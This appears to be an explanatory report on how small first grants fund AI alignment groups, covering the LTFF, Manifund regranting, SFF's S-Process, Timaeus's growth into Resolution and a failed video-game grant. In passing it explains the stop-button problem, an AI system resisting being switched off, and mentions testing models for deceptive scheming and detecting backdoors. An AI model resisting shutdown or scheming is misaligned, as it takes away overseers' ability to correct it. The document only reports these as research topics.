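# What became of AI alignment organizations that began with small first grants

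## How alignment groups get their first money, and what counts as an outcome

AI alignment is research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of it happens inside AI companies and universities, and some in small nonprofits and informal research groups that depend on donations. Few of those groups started with a large grant. More often, one or two people wrote a short application, or happened to talk to someone with money to give, and got enough to work for a few months.

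Donors disagree about how well small first grants to alignment groups have worked. Some point to a handful of tiny grants that led to large organizations, and think these successes justify all the other grants. Others reply that nobody has properly tracked what happened to the rest. Judging between these views requires knowing who makes the first grants and how they choose, and agreeing on what counts as success or failure for a group.

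### The usual path

A first grant is the first outside money a group receives for its work, before any large institutional funder has backed it. It is often less than $150,000 and can be far smaller. EA Funds is a grantmaking body within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In August 2026, EA Funds argued that whether a pilot project runs at all often depends on getting a first $25,000.

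If the early work looks promising, the next grants tend to be a few hundred thousand dollars. One funder at this level is Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and rarely considers anything under $200,000, according to Manifund, a platform for small grants. The last step is a large institutional funder, usually Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which directs much of the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Funding can grow greatly between the first step and the last. Timaeus, for example, began in 2023 with $143,000 and has since merged into an organization with a $160 million grant, Manifund reports.

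Large funders could in principle make small grants too, but EA Funds says they operate at a scale where it is rarely practical to evaluate small requests or to answer within weeks. A $25,000 request takes more than a hundredth of the work of a $2.5 million one, so a busy programme officer will sensibly spend the time on the larger request.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place to ask for a first grant, and it took applications from anyone. By EA Funds' count, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and the announcement of its closure in August 2026, an average of about $43,000 each.

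A small committee chose the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees. In the first round of 2019, the members voted independently and then discussed the applications until they agreed on 21 grantees and a total of $875,150. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) sets out the reasoning. Most of the money was unexpected. A donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications closed, and the committee reopened them for two weeks. In later years, the managers scored each application and funded those whose average score was high enough. Most of these managers spent the bulk of their time running organizations or doing research, which the fund preferred because it wanted the judgement of people who did the kind of work it funded.

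The Long-Term Future Fund's standard for making grants depended on how much money it had. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and when the fund set about reducing that dependence, it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. This makes it hard to compare groups funded in different years. A higher success rate among one year's grantees may only mean that the fund had less money that year and was more selective.

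### Regranting

Regranting does away with the committee. A donor gives budgets to chosen individuals, the regrantors, and each decides what to fund.

The FTX Future Fund brought regranting to AI safety on a large scale in 2022. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and it paid its regrantors for their work. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. Grantees did not receive money they had been promised, and the bankruptcy estate might try to recover what they had already received. A young group that closed in 2023 may therefore have closed because it lost its funder, so its closure is weak evidence that the original grant was a mistake.

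Manifund has run AI safety regranting every year since 2023. It reports that it had given out $5.2 million this way by the time it began raising money for 2026, including $2 million from 13 regrantors in 2025. Each regrantor starts with $100,000 or more and typically makes grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The money can reach a grantee's bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant.

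Manifund's main decision is whom to trust with a budget as a regrantor. It looks for people who have a record of spotting good projects early, at least five hours a month to spare, and contacts that the large funders lack. It mostly avoids people who already make grants for a living. It asks regrantors to favour projects within their own networks, and thinks bigger funders should already know about any group that has raised more than $1 million. It publishes every grant with the regrantor's name and reasons. Manifund keeps a veto but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor, and it allows regrantors to fund their own projects, with closer scrutiny.

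Few of these regrants launch an organization, so the total number of regrants is the wrong denominator for calculating how often new organizations succeed. *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from Manifund's 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, and more than half were for less than $10,000. Many paid for conference travel, a poster, a workshop or a few months of one person's time. About 30% of the cycle's money went to three groups that were already operating: Forethought, Lightcone Infrastructure and Apart Research. The closest thing to a large early grant was $150,000 from one regrantor to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, and even that was bridge funding.

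### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It makes grants in rounds, using an algorithm it calls the S-Process, short for "simulation process".

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) explains the central device, the marginal value function. For each application, a recommender specifies how valuable the next dollar would be once the applicant has received a given amount. The software then allocates the recommender's budget, giving each dollar to the application where the recommender values it most. Suppose a recommender with $100,000 thinks that the first $40,000 would do the most good at a two-person group and the rest would do the most good at an older lab. The group gets $40,000 and the lab gets $60,000.

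Funders specify the same kind of function for the recommenders, which determines how much money each recommender directs. The recommenders then meet, argue and revise their inputs until the last meeting. In the round where the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $21.29 million, the funders could also make some final adjustments. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, put the 2026 round at $20 million to $40 million. He was one of six recommenders on its main track, and the freedom and fairness tracks had three each.

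This process takes a while, and a founder with no salary may not be able to wait. SFF therefore also gives budgets to speculation grantors, who can fund a project before the round ends. If the round later funds the same project, the grantor's budget is repaid. A speculation grant also guarantees that the recommenders will evaluate the application. Recommenders can admit applications without one, but Oliver Habryka, whose team develops software for the S-Process, would not tell applicants that a speculation grant is optional in any meaningful way. One person's quick decision can therefore determine whether a new group is considered for much larger sums.

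Sometimes grantors give more in a quick decision than a slower review later recommends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives a total of $19.86 million, including $0.85 million that speculation grantors had already paid out beyond what the round recommended. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the next year's excess at $0.59 million. Public figures rarely show an early guess alongside a second opinion, but these measure only disagreement about grant size, not how the projects turned out.

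Lightspeed Grants used the same process as SFF and drew mainly on the same donor. It opened in 2023 with a $5 million budget and a minimal application, and invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million. It eventually recommended $9.62 million, which SFF included in its own $21.29 million total at Tallinn's request, so adding the two programmes' totals would count that money twice.

### What changed in 2026

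In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, by the fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, gives several reasons. Parikh stresses that these are his own and that other managers may weigh them differently.

One reason is that several other funders now run high-volume programmes for research, career changes and policy work, whereas few made grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017. Parikh also doubts that a shortage of evaluators' hours is holding the field back. He thinks full-time grantmakers spend too little time in contact with the work to form deep views of their own, and are slow to change course. He and his colleagues also had other things to do that seemed more valuable to them.

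The remaining reason, legal risk, bears most directly on first grants. Parikh writes that many of the grants he was most excited about also carried the most legal risk for CEA. These were grants to individuals, for-profit companies, and work close to policy and advocacy. They took up disproportionate time, and he noticed that what CEA could comfortably handle was shaping which grants he would consider. A new project is quite likely to be one person without a legal entity, so these difficulties most affect the applicants a small-grant fund exists to serve. Parikh calls the tradeoff reasonable for CEA but says he no longer wants to make it. CEA is working on smoother procedures for the successor fund.

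That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched on 11 August 2026 (*Transformative AI Fund*, EA Forum, 2026). It has a new name because Parikh thinks the LTFF's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own. The LTFF had roughly $3.7 million left. About $0.9 million of that seeded the new fund, and the old managers kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects.

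Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The fund is meant to prepare for a large increase in philanthropy from AI fortunes, which EA Funds expects soon. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of $37 billion to $100 billion a year and worries that too few organizations will be able to use the money. Starting those organizations takes small grants, most of which will achieve little or nothing. The fund has been open to applications since August. It promised a first quarterly report before the end of the year and does not appear to have published one by November.

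Most of the LTFF's remaining balance was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka, himself an LTFF manager, opened in the summer of 2026. It offers the S-Process to any funder. Evaluators rank projects in the order in which they would fund them, and funders either rank projects themselves or rank the evaluators they trust. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. In an example from Lightcone Commons, one funder is willing to give up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. If the first funder had twice the second's budget, it would pay about $67,000 and the second about $83,000.

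The platform has its own version of the speculation grant. Funders can give invited individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allotted to that project in the next round goes back to the grantor. Funders can also repay part of a grant if the project narrowly misses being funded in the round, which should make grantors a little more willing to take risks. Habryka wants to drop SFF's rule that an application needs such a grant to enter the round on equal terms.

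Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. At the launch, Lightcone Commons published a tentative list of funders, with $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others put in $10 million, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers also make grants, were to add about $2 million each. Meeting Tallinn's condition would take about $1 million more from smaller or anonymous donors. Applications closed in late August, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the round's grants had been decided. It has since begun taking applications on behalf of an Epistemics Fund, which its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* describes as sponsored by the nonprofit Ought.

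Alignment groups now have more places to apply for money. The website grantmaking.ai, for instance, opened a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000 in the summer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. But many of these places share applications or a funder. Lightcone Commons imported live applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and Tallinn's money supports SFF, Lightspeed and the Commons. One reader of the closing announcement welcomed Lightcone's decision to waive its 5% fees on the LTFF's money, but pointed out that fees were never the main conflict of interest. The field is so small that grantmakers and grantees are often friends or former colleagues.

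Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the value or revenue of the leading AI companies fell by, say, 80% within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. The collapse of FTX hurt young groups by wiping out one funder's fortune, and a crash in AI shares could hit several of their funders at once.

### What counts as an outcome

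A group belongs in the count only if its small grant came before large institutional money. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive scheming, doesn't qualify, because Open Philanthropy and SFF had already put in $2 million before Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 in the second half of 2023. Manifund calls the grant less exciting than others on its list for that reason. Apollo has grown from eight people to around forty, but this growth isn't evidence of what a small first grant does, though it may well vindicate Apollo's early funders.

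For the groups that pass, there are five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Established | Has paid staff, more than one major funder or a multi-year grant, and published work after its first grant ended |
| Continuing small | Active within the past year, but short of at least one of the conditions above |
| Stalled | No visible staff, output or new funding for a year |
| Absorbed | The team or its work continues inside another body |
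| Closed | Operations have formally ended |

These categories measure survival and growth, not research quality. A group that continues small on a single funder's annual grant may do better research than an established one. "Absorbed" covers both a merger between two thriving teams and the rescue of one that had run out of money. "Stalled" depends on what an outsider can see, and some projects keep quiet on purpose. Manifund publishes everything, so it has sent projects that need privacy to other funders, including the LTFF. Some LTFF grantees that look inactive from outside may therefore still be working.

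Many first grants did not go to organizations. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave one independent researcher $25,000 for six months of work. In that time he released a software library that interpretability researchers (who study the inner workings of AI models) now use widely, and he went on to lead a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Because no organization exists today, a literal reading of the table would count this as a stalled group. But a project that ends on schedule has not failed, and it should stay out of the organizational count whether or not its output was useful.

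A second researcher received $7,200 for five weeks of his time. A year later he founded an organization, which has since raised more than $2 million. Whether the $7,200 was that organization's first grant is debatable, since the organization did not yet exist. But if it is counted as a success, the tally must also include all the other people who got a few weeks' pay and founded nothing.

A tool can also stay in use after the team that made it disbands. In early 2024, a PhD student and an undergraduate received $190,000, a little more than the usual first grant, and paid consultants to write 3,600 questions testing for hazardous knowledge. The questions became the standard benchmark in their subfield, according to Manifund, which has an interest in presenting its own grants favorably. If the two had called themselves an institute and later shut it down, it would count as closed even though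 people were still using the benchmark.

The same difficulty arises if we apply the table to a funder, the LTFF. It has closed, but some of its managers are still choosing grants, many of its pending applications have moved to another platform, and a quarter of its final money is funding its successor's first grants.

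## The case that a few large successes justify the small grants

Hits-based giving means funding many risky projects, expecting a few very large successes to make up for the rest. EA Funds built its Transformative AI Fund on this idea. It expects most of the fund's grants to return little or nothing and "the occasional home run" to justify the portfolio, and it tells donors who don't accept this that they may have a good reason to give elsewhere. Manifund goes further about its regranting and thinks that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program".

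EA Funds predicts that a few large successes will justify its small grants. It has yet to make most of those grants, so the prediction could be right even if its first fifty all failed. Manifund claims that its grants have already paid off, so it needs to show a success whose value can be calculated. Its main example is the research group Timaeus.

### Why one success could be enough

Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $50,000 each, for a total of $5 million. If one leads to work worth $10 million and the other 99 achieve nothing, the success rate is only 1%, but the work is worth twice what the fund spent. An ordinary failure can't lose more than its $50,000, so a large enough success can justify all the grants without anyone investigating the failures. This assumes that the success has been valued correctly and that none of the other grants did serious harm.

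Holders of this view also have a reason to expect the big successes to start small. EA Funds argues that the field has many programmes for training people and far fewer for starting organizations. Reliable early funding can lead more people to try founding one, because someone with a safe job offer has to weigh it against months of uncertain fundraising. Large grants to established organizations come later, after someone has paid for those organizations to start.

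Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes another reason why early money is scarce, which it calls "funder chicken": each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay, which delays the project. Venture capitalists hurry to invest because the first backers of a good start-up own part of it, but early donors get no such stake. Manifund concludes that the timing of a donation can matter more than its recipient. It thinks the first donation to MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra donation today, though it gives no figures.

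Manifund also values speed itself. It cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If three months could matter that much, Manifund argues, helping a safety project start three months sooner is very valuable. The comparison is loose, since a research group that starts early doesn't lengthen anyone's lead. But if little time is left for alignment research, a few months are a larger share of it.

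Early money may be less scarce now than it was in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes an initial $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to establish an institute, approved 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving has also started Project Tailwind, a programme to find and fund founders of ambitious AI safety projects. A founder can therefore now get a large grant without getting a small one first. But Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, and most people who apply for $25,000 have nothing comparable to show a large funder.

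### From a six-month project to a $160 million grant

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden asked for money to find out whether developmental interpretability, a new line of alignment research, was worth pursuing. A neural network's inner workings sometimes reorganize abruptly during training, which the researchers call a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Researchers in the field try to detect these transitions and work out what structure each one produces, hoping eventually to spot dangerous capabilities or values as they form.

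The team had just run a summit on the underlying mathematics, singular learning theory, with about 40 people attending in person and 140 online. In their Manifund proposal, they promised papers within six months and a clear idea of whether the approach was worth pursuing. The proposal also included a fellowship to assess whether the work might inadvertently speed up AI capabilities. They had no other funding yet, though they had applied to Lightspeed Grants and SFF for broader support.

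Four of Manifund's regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, gave a total of $143,200 to fund Hoogland's proposal. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) thinks the proposal suited regranting very well because Hubinger had mentored Hoogland through MATS, and so knew things about him that a donor reading it could not. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, calls his views of its regrants "low-confidence hot takes".

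The money came in August, and Timaeus announced its launch in October. It said then that the strongest criticism of its approach it knew of was that nobody knew how common phase transitions were in training, though they do occur, or whether they made a good target for alignment research. It also said it could use another $500,000, and later that autumn SFF gave it $455,000.

Timaeus grew at an ordinary pace for the next two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $343,000 for it in 2024. In a second appeal on Manifund, Timaeus sought $670,000 and raised $80,680. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000 in January 2025, made on Coefficient Giving's advice. Manifund also reports a $2 million grant from the same funder that year. SFF's 2025 round added $70,000 and another $206,000 in matching funds.

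In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new nonprofit, Sequent, which it was founding with researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus and three from AISI, including Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. Two weeks later Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the nonprofit would be called Resolution instead, because a friend's start-up was already named Sequent. Resolution planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It would pursue many lines of theory and experiment at once and use AI systems to speed up the research.

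Coefficient Giving provided $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. According to Resolution, $108 million is the base, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and Coefficient Giving is the sole funder for now.

Resolution has grown quickly since. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, within a couple of months it had found offices, was approaching 30 staff and was looking for a chief operating officer. A team that works on agent foundations, the general theory of goal-directed systems, then joined. Its members say in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that their joining shouldn't be taken as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does. Timaeus counts as absorbed, but it had already grown well beyond its first grant.

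### The 53-fold return

Manifund's staff would like early donors to be able to own and sell a stake in a nonprofit's impact, and they have estimated what their regrantors' stake in Timaeus would now be worth. They credit Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, because roughly half the founding team seems to them to have come from Timaeus, but Irving may deserve a lot of the credit. That is about 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate of return, the regrantors' $143,200 would be worth about $7.6 million, so this one regrant would be worth more than the $5.2 million that all of Manifund's regranting had cost.

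The 53 is a ratio between two imaginary share prices. Suppose Timaeus had sold a tenth of itself for $599,700 in 2023 and another tenth for $32 million in 2026. The whole would have been worth about $6 million in 2023 and $320 million in 2026, or 53 times as much. Any other fraction gives the same ratio, as long as it stays the same from year to year. Manifund states that it assumes a constant fraction and that it treats all the donations in a year as a single funding round.

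A shorter calculation gives the same figure. The regrantors supplied 24% of the money Timaeus raised in 2023, so they get 24% of whatever credit Timaeus deserves for the $160 million. The result therefore depends heavily on how much credit Timaeus gets and on whether the total should include the conditional $52 million.

| Share of the grant credited to Timaeus | Value of the regrantors' stake, counting $160 million | Value of the stake, counting only the $108 million base |
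|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9 million | $1.3 million |
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $5.16 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |

With the full grant, the stake covers the $5.2 million if Timaeus gets at least about 14% of the credit. Manifund's own figure of 20% would be slightly too low with only the base grant.

The public evidence doesn't settle which share is right. Timaeus would get more than half if credit were divided by number of founders. But Coefficient Giving describes the grant as support for "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" and doesn't mention Timaeus. That is one sentence in a general update and hardly a division of credit, but it gives no reason to prefer 20% to 10%. Much of the money will also pay for things that neither founding group brought, such as computing power, new hires and regrants to researchers elsewhere. Shares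 of 10% and 20% are both reasonable, but at 10% the regrant doesn't pay for the programme.

Manifund treats 2023 as one funding round, which probably understates the regrantors' stake in Timaeus. The regrantors committed their money before Timaeus launched, while SFF gave afterward, and a start-up would have charged the earlier investors less for the same shares.

However, the calculation also ignores dilution, which leads it to overstate the value of the regrantors' stake. Start-ups usually raise money by issuing new shares, which reduces the fraction of the company that earlier investors own. If Timaeus had issued new shares amounting to a tenth of the company in each of the three years after 2023, the stake would be worth $5.6 million. At a fifth each year, it would be worth $3.9 million, which is less than the programme cost.

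Almost all of the return also comes from one decision in 2026, the Resolution grant, which multiplied the value of the stake by nine. Based on the $3.5 million that Manifund says Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus in 2025, the stake would be worth about $0.8 million by the same method, or a sixth of the programme's cost.

Some of the jump may reflect the merged team's promise, but Coefficient Giving also had far more to give. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much. If we scale Timaeus's $32 million down by the same factor, the regrantors' stake is worth about $1.3 million. We make this adjustment because the case for early grants depends on money having been scarcer in 2023 and able to do more then. If so, it is inconsistent to count a dollar granted in 2026 as equal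 to a dollar that regrantors spent in 2023. A venture capitalist wouldn't adjust in this way, because a profit is worth the same to an investor whether or not it came from a boom.

### Does later funding measure value?

All these figures measure a group's worth by the money it raises later. This is roughly fair in business. Investors who buy shares at a high price are also guessing, but whether they eventually make or lose money depends on whether customers pay for the product.

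A nonprofit's donors get no such return. The $160 million is a cost to Coefficient Giving, which could have spent it on something else. If Resolution spent every dollar and learned nothing, Manifund's formula would still show a 53-fold return. A group that reached the same results on a tenth of the budget would look like a far worse investment by this measure.

The grant suggests that Coefficient Giving expects Resolution's work to be worth more than $160 million, but its size doesn't show how much more, and that difference is the gain. Coefficient Giving calls its dollar figures a proxy for finding opportunities it is excited about, and doesn't treat spending as the goal. The conditional $52 million won't show the gain either, because it depends on hiring and computing needs, so Resolution could collect all of it without a single research success.

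Resolution's founders write that all of their research bets could fail, and that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced systems. That judgement presumably includes Timaeus, where four of them had been working.

Timaeus says in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* that its 2023 project succeeded and validated its approach. Richardson agrees, pointing to numerous papers and to talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, though he admits that he isn't well placed to judge how likely the approach is to succeed. Both have a stake in the project being seen as a success. Still, the regrantors funded the work to find out whether the idea was worth pursuing, and a good deal of published research followed.

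The results of the second Manifund grant were mixed. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reviews the four proposed projects. Timaeus never built its planned detector for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It didn't do the jailbreaking project, though it studied related questions elsewhere. Its work on a new kind of evaluation remained mostly unpublished, but some of the ideas went into a paper that AISI funded. The fourth project led to a position paper and further work that appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Timaeus had received only an eighth of what it asked for, so it was never likely to finish everything. This is a respectable record for a small research group, but nobody has a way to put a dollar value on it for comparison with $5.2 million.

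### The best reply

A defender of hits-based giving can answer that donors have to decide now, while it may take many years to learn whether alignment research was worth funding, and that until then the best evidence available is what well-informed people choose to do. Coefficient Giving, which says it turns down many proposals, including good ones, had been funding Timaeus since early 2025. AISI had funded Timaeus too. Irving and two AISI colleagues then founded an organization with Timaeus's staff, and Resolution says that having worked together was one of the main reasons. All of these people had seen the research up close and had other uses for their money or time. Their choices are better evidence than Manifund's opinion of its own grant, although they can't show that the research will succeed.

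EA Funds' case depends only on its prediction that small first grants will occasionally lead to something very large. Timaeus makes that prediction believable, whatever the regrantors' stake is worth.

Manifund needs a stronger argument, because it says the programme has already paid off. Its case would be better without the imaginary shares. The programme's $5.2 million is a little over 3% of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving is paying. If Resolution turns out to be worth at least $160 million, the whole regranting programme has paid for itself as long as the 2023 regrant accounts for about 3% of that value. That share seems modest, since by Hoogland's account the regrant let the team start months earlier. Manifund can also point to other successes.

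A 3% improvement is too small to detect. Nobody can tell by looking at Resolution whether one grant in 2023 made it 1% or 6% better, yet the regrant has repaid less than a third of the programme's cost if the figure is 1% and nearly twice the cost if it is 6%. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, which suggests a low figure, but he wrote that before the merger.

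## The case that success stories cannot stand in for a full count

Critics of small first grants mostly accept that successes like Timaeus happen, but they doubt that anyone can judge a funder by successes it selected itself.

The argument starts from the fact that funders choose which grants to talk about. Manifund publishes every regrant, but when it makes the case for regranting, it understandably leads with the ones that went well. The LTFF kept a public database of grants and published its reasons for many of them. *July 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on 18 grantees who received $982,469 in total, announced that these public write-ups had become optional for grantees. The write-ups were usually written before anyone could know how a project would go, so the change didn't hide failures in particular, but it left outsiders with less to check the results against.

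The critics add that successes are much easier to see than failures. Successful groups hire people, publish papers and thank their early funders. A group that gives up after five months may never have had a website, and hardly anyone announces that a small project came to nothing. Someone who searches for it later and finds nothing can't tell whether it failed or is working in private.

If both points are right, a list of successes can't show how good a funder is at choosing. Two funds might each make grants of $50,000 and show donors the same three thriving groups. If the first fund made 20 grants, it spent $1 million, or about $333,000 per success. If the second made 200, it spent $10 million, or about $3.3 million per success. Their appeals to donors could be identical, although the first fund got ten times as many successes per dollar.

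The number of grants matters most when the value of the successes is modest or uncertain, and for Timaeus it is very uncertain. A believer in hits-based giving can reply that the difference between the two funds may not matter, because both were well worth supporting if each of the three groups does work worth $20 million. But if each group's work is worth $1 million, the first fund tripled its money and the second lost $7 million.

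The critics' argument is weaker against a funder that publishes its total spending, as Manifund and EA Funds both do. A donor can divide that total by the number of successes to get the cost per success, without knowing anything about the failures. But this figure doesn't show whether the funder chose well. If 1.5% of all applicants would have thrived with a grant, the second fund could have matched its record by choosing at random. The figure also doesn't show which kinds of project tend to fail, or whether any of them did harm. Donors need to know these things to decide which funder to support.

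### The video game nobody could find

*Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the best-known example of a failure that stayed out of sight. Nicolae had noticed that EA Funds published reports on the grants it made but very little about their outcomes, and went through its database to look for them.

In July 2022, the LTFF approved $100,000 for a company called Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI system with a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The game was meant to explain this to the public and to people in science and engineering. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game online except in EA Funds' listing. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator called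 NewCity, in 2020, but had since stopped developing it and put the source code online.

Nicolae also doubted that the game would have achieved much if it had appeared, because Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had explained the problem clearly on YouTube in 2017. The post compares the grant with the 20 to 30 children's lives that $100,000 might have saved. That comparison is unfair to the fund's managers, who had promised donors to spend the money on the long-term future, but it is reasonable for a donor who hasn't decided where to give.

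Nicolae reported finding many other cases, some of them worse. They included online creators who had made very little during their funding period and independent researchers who hadn't published a paper. The post doesn't list them, and Nicolae chose Lone Pine Games partly because it was a company rather than an individual. Nicolae wants a thorough evaluation of everything EA Funds has paid for since 2017, to see whether the grants broadly did what they were supposed to do.

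One failure picked from hundreds of grants is no more representative than one success. A commenter made this point by asking for a sample chosen to favour neither side. Lone Pine Games was also an existing company with a product, so it doesn't belong in a tally of young alignment groups. The case is better evidence of how long a failure can go unnoticed. A $100,000 project had apparently produced nothing, and nobody discussed this publicly until someone happened to read through the database.

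Another commenter had examined EA Funds for a criticism contest in 2022 and concluded that it had taken in about $50 million without publishing an assessment of its grants after they ended. This conclusion overlooked a 2021 review of LTFF grantees, but the commenter replied that a review of about two dozen grants made little difference to it.

### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, the main evaluator of the video game grant, replied to Nicolae. He agreed that the developer didn't seem to have done very much with the money, which made the grant a bad one in retrospect, though something might still appear. He said he probably wouldn't make the grant again, and added that the fund had made it at the peak of a period when money was abundant, partly because of FTX, and good projects were hard to find.

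Habryka's main defence was that most early-stage ventures end this way. Most software start-ups produce nothing of value, and at market salaries $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent engineer's time. He had wasted many years of engineering work at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization he runs, and thought its successes had more than made up for them.

He was blunter about Nicolae's claim that donors expected analysis comparable to that of GiveWell, which studies the costs and effects of global health charities in detail before recommending them. For work on the long-term future, he wrote, "Such analysis does not exist", and anyone offering to sell it is lying. He said donors who want that rigour should give to global health and not to the LTFF. Another of the fund's managers added that GiveWell's average grant was over $5 million, more than 100 times the LTFF's, so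 nobody could expect the same amount of work to go into each.

This is a persuasive defence of one failed grant. If most ventures fail, a single failure should not surprise a donor.

Saying that failure is the default doesn't answer the request for a count, though. It is a claim about how often projects fail, and it matters a great deal to donors whether the LTFF's failure rate is 60% or 98%. The comparison with venture capital is awkward for the same reason. Investors in a venture fund eventually learn the return on the whole portfolio, including every company that went bust, but LTFF donors have no such number. They have Habryka's judgement, which may well be good, but he is judging his own decisions.

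A count also needs less rigour than GiveWell's work. GiveWell's estimates are mostly about what a grant will do, and it began evaluating its own past grants only in 2025, when it found that some had done much better than predicted and some worse. Checking whether a developer released a game is far easier than estimating how much good the game did. The LTFF was also well placed to check, because its grantees send in progress reports every six months. One manager told Nicolae's readers that, as far as they knew, the developer had put in the promised hours, which no outsider could have learned from the database.

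A commenter on the post distinguished between funded projects that finish but don't matter and those that never deliver anything. Nobody can reliably predict whether a game will catch on, but someone who takes money to make a game should normally end up with one. Similarly, a new research group can't promise a discovery, but it can promise to write up what it tried. Hits-based giving is a good reason to tolerate the first kind of failure but a much weaker excuse for the second, because if many projects never deliver anything, the fund probably needs to choose its grantees more carefully.

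Another commenter overstated the problem by complaining that a fund that expects most of its grants to fail can never call any of them a mistake, and so can't learn. Habryka said that he probably wouldn't make the grant now, and a participant who defended the fund's general approach guessed that the application had fallen short of the fund's standards even in 2022. But they said so in public only after an outsider had raised the matter. A fund could answer the complaint in advance by stating how many of its grants it expects to fail. Another reader suggested the similar step of labelling long shots as such when the fund makes the grants.

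Habryka's side has one good statistical argument against relying too much on a count. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants and exactly one becomes a huge success. The chance of that result is 27% if the fund's true success rate is one in 50, 37% if it is one in 100, and 30% if it is one in 200. So the result barely distinguishes a fund from another with four times the success rate. Even a complete count of the very large successes could take decades to show which funds choose well. Ordinary outcomes are more informative because there are more of them. If one fund's grantees finish their projects 80% of the time and another's only half the time, 100 grants each would make the difference obvious.

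### Criticism of the people who choose

Jason Green-Lowe complains more broadly that AI safety funders choose badly because they have never learned how other foundations choose. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had lost its funding and shut down by the time he published this criticism in 2025. All five of the funders he criticizes had turned his group down at some point, so he had an unusually close look at their methods but also an obvious reason to dislike them.

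Green-Lowe used LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies to take a census of the people making AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found six who had worked for mainstream charities. One had been a chief development officer for a decade, which is mostly a fundraising job, and three had spent a few years as team leads or front-line staff. The other two had held brief roles unrelated to grantmaking. None seemed to have made grants outside the effective altruism movement. He left out staff who work on other causes, such as a Longview grantmaker who had spent a decade on nuclear security at the Carnegie Corporation. He sent the five funders a draft a week before publishing, and says none of their corrections affected his main point.

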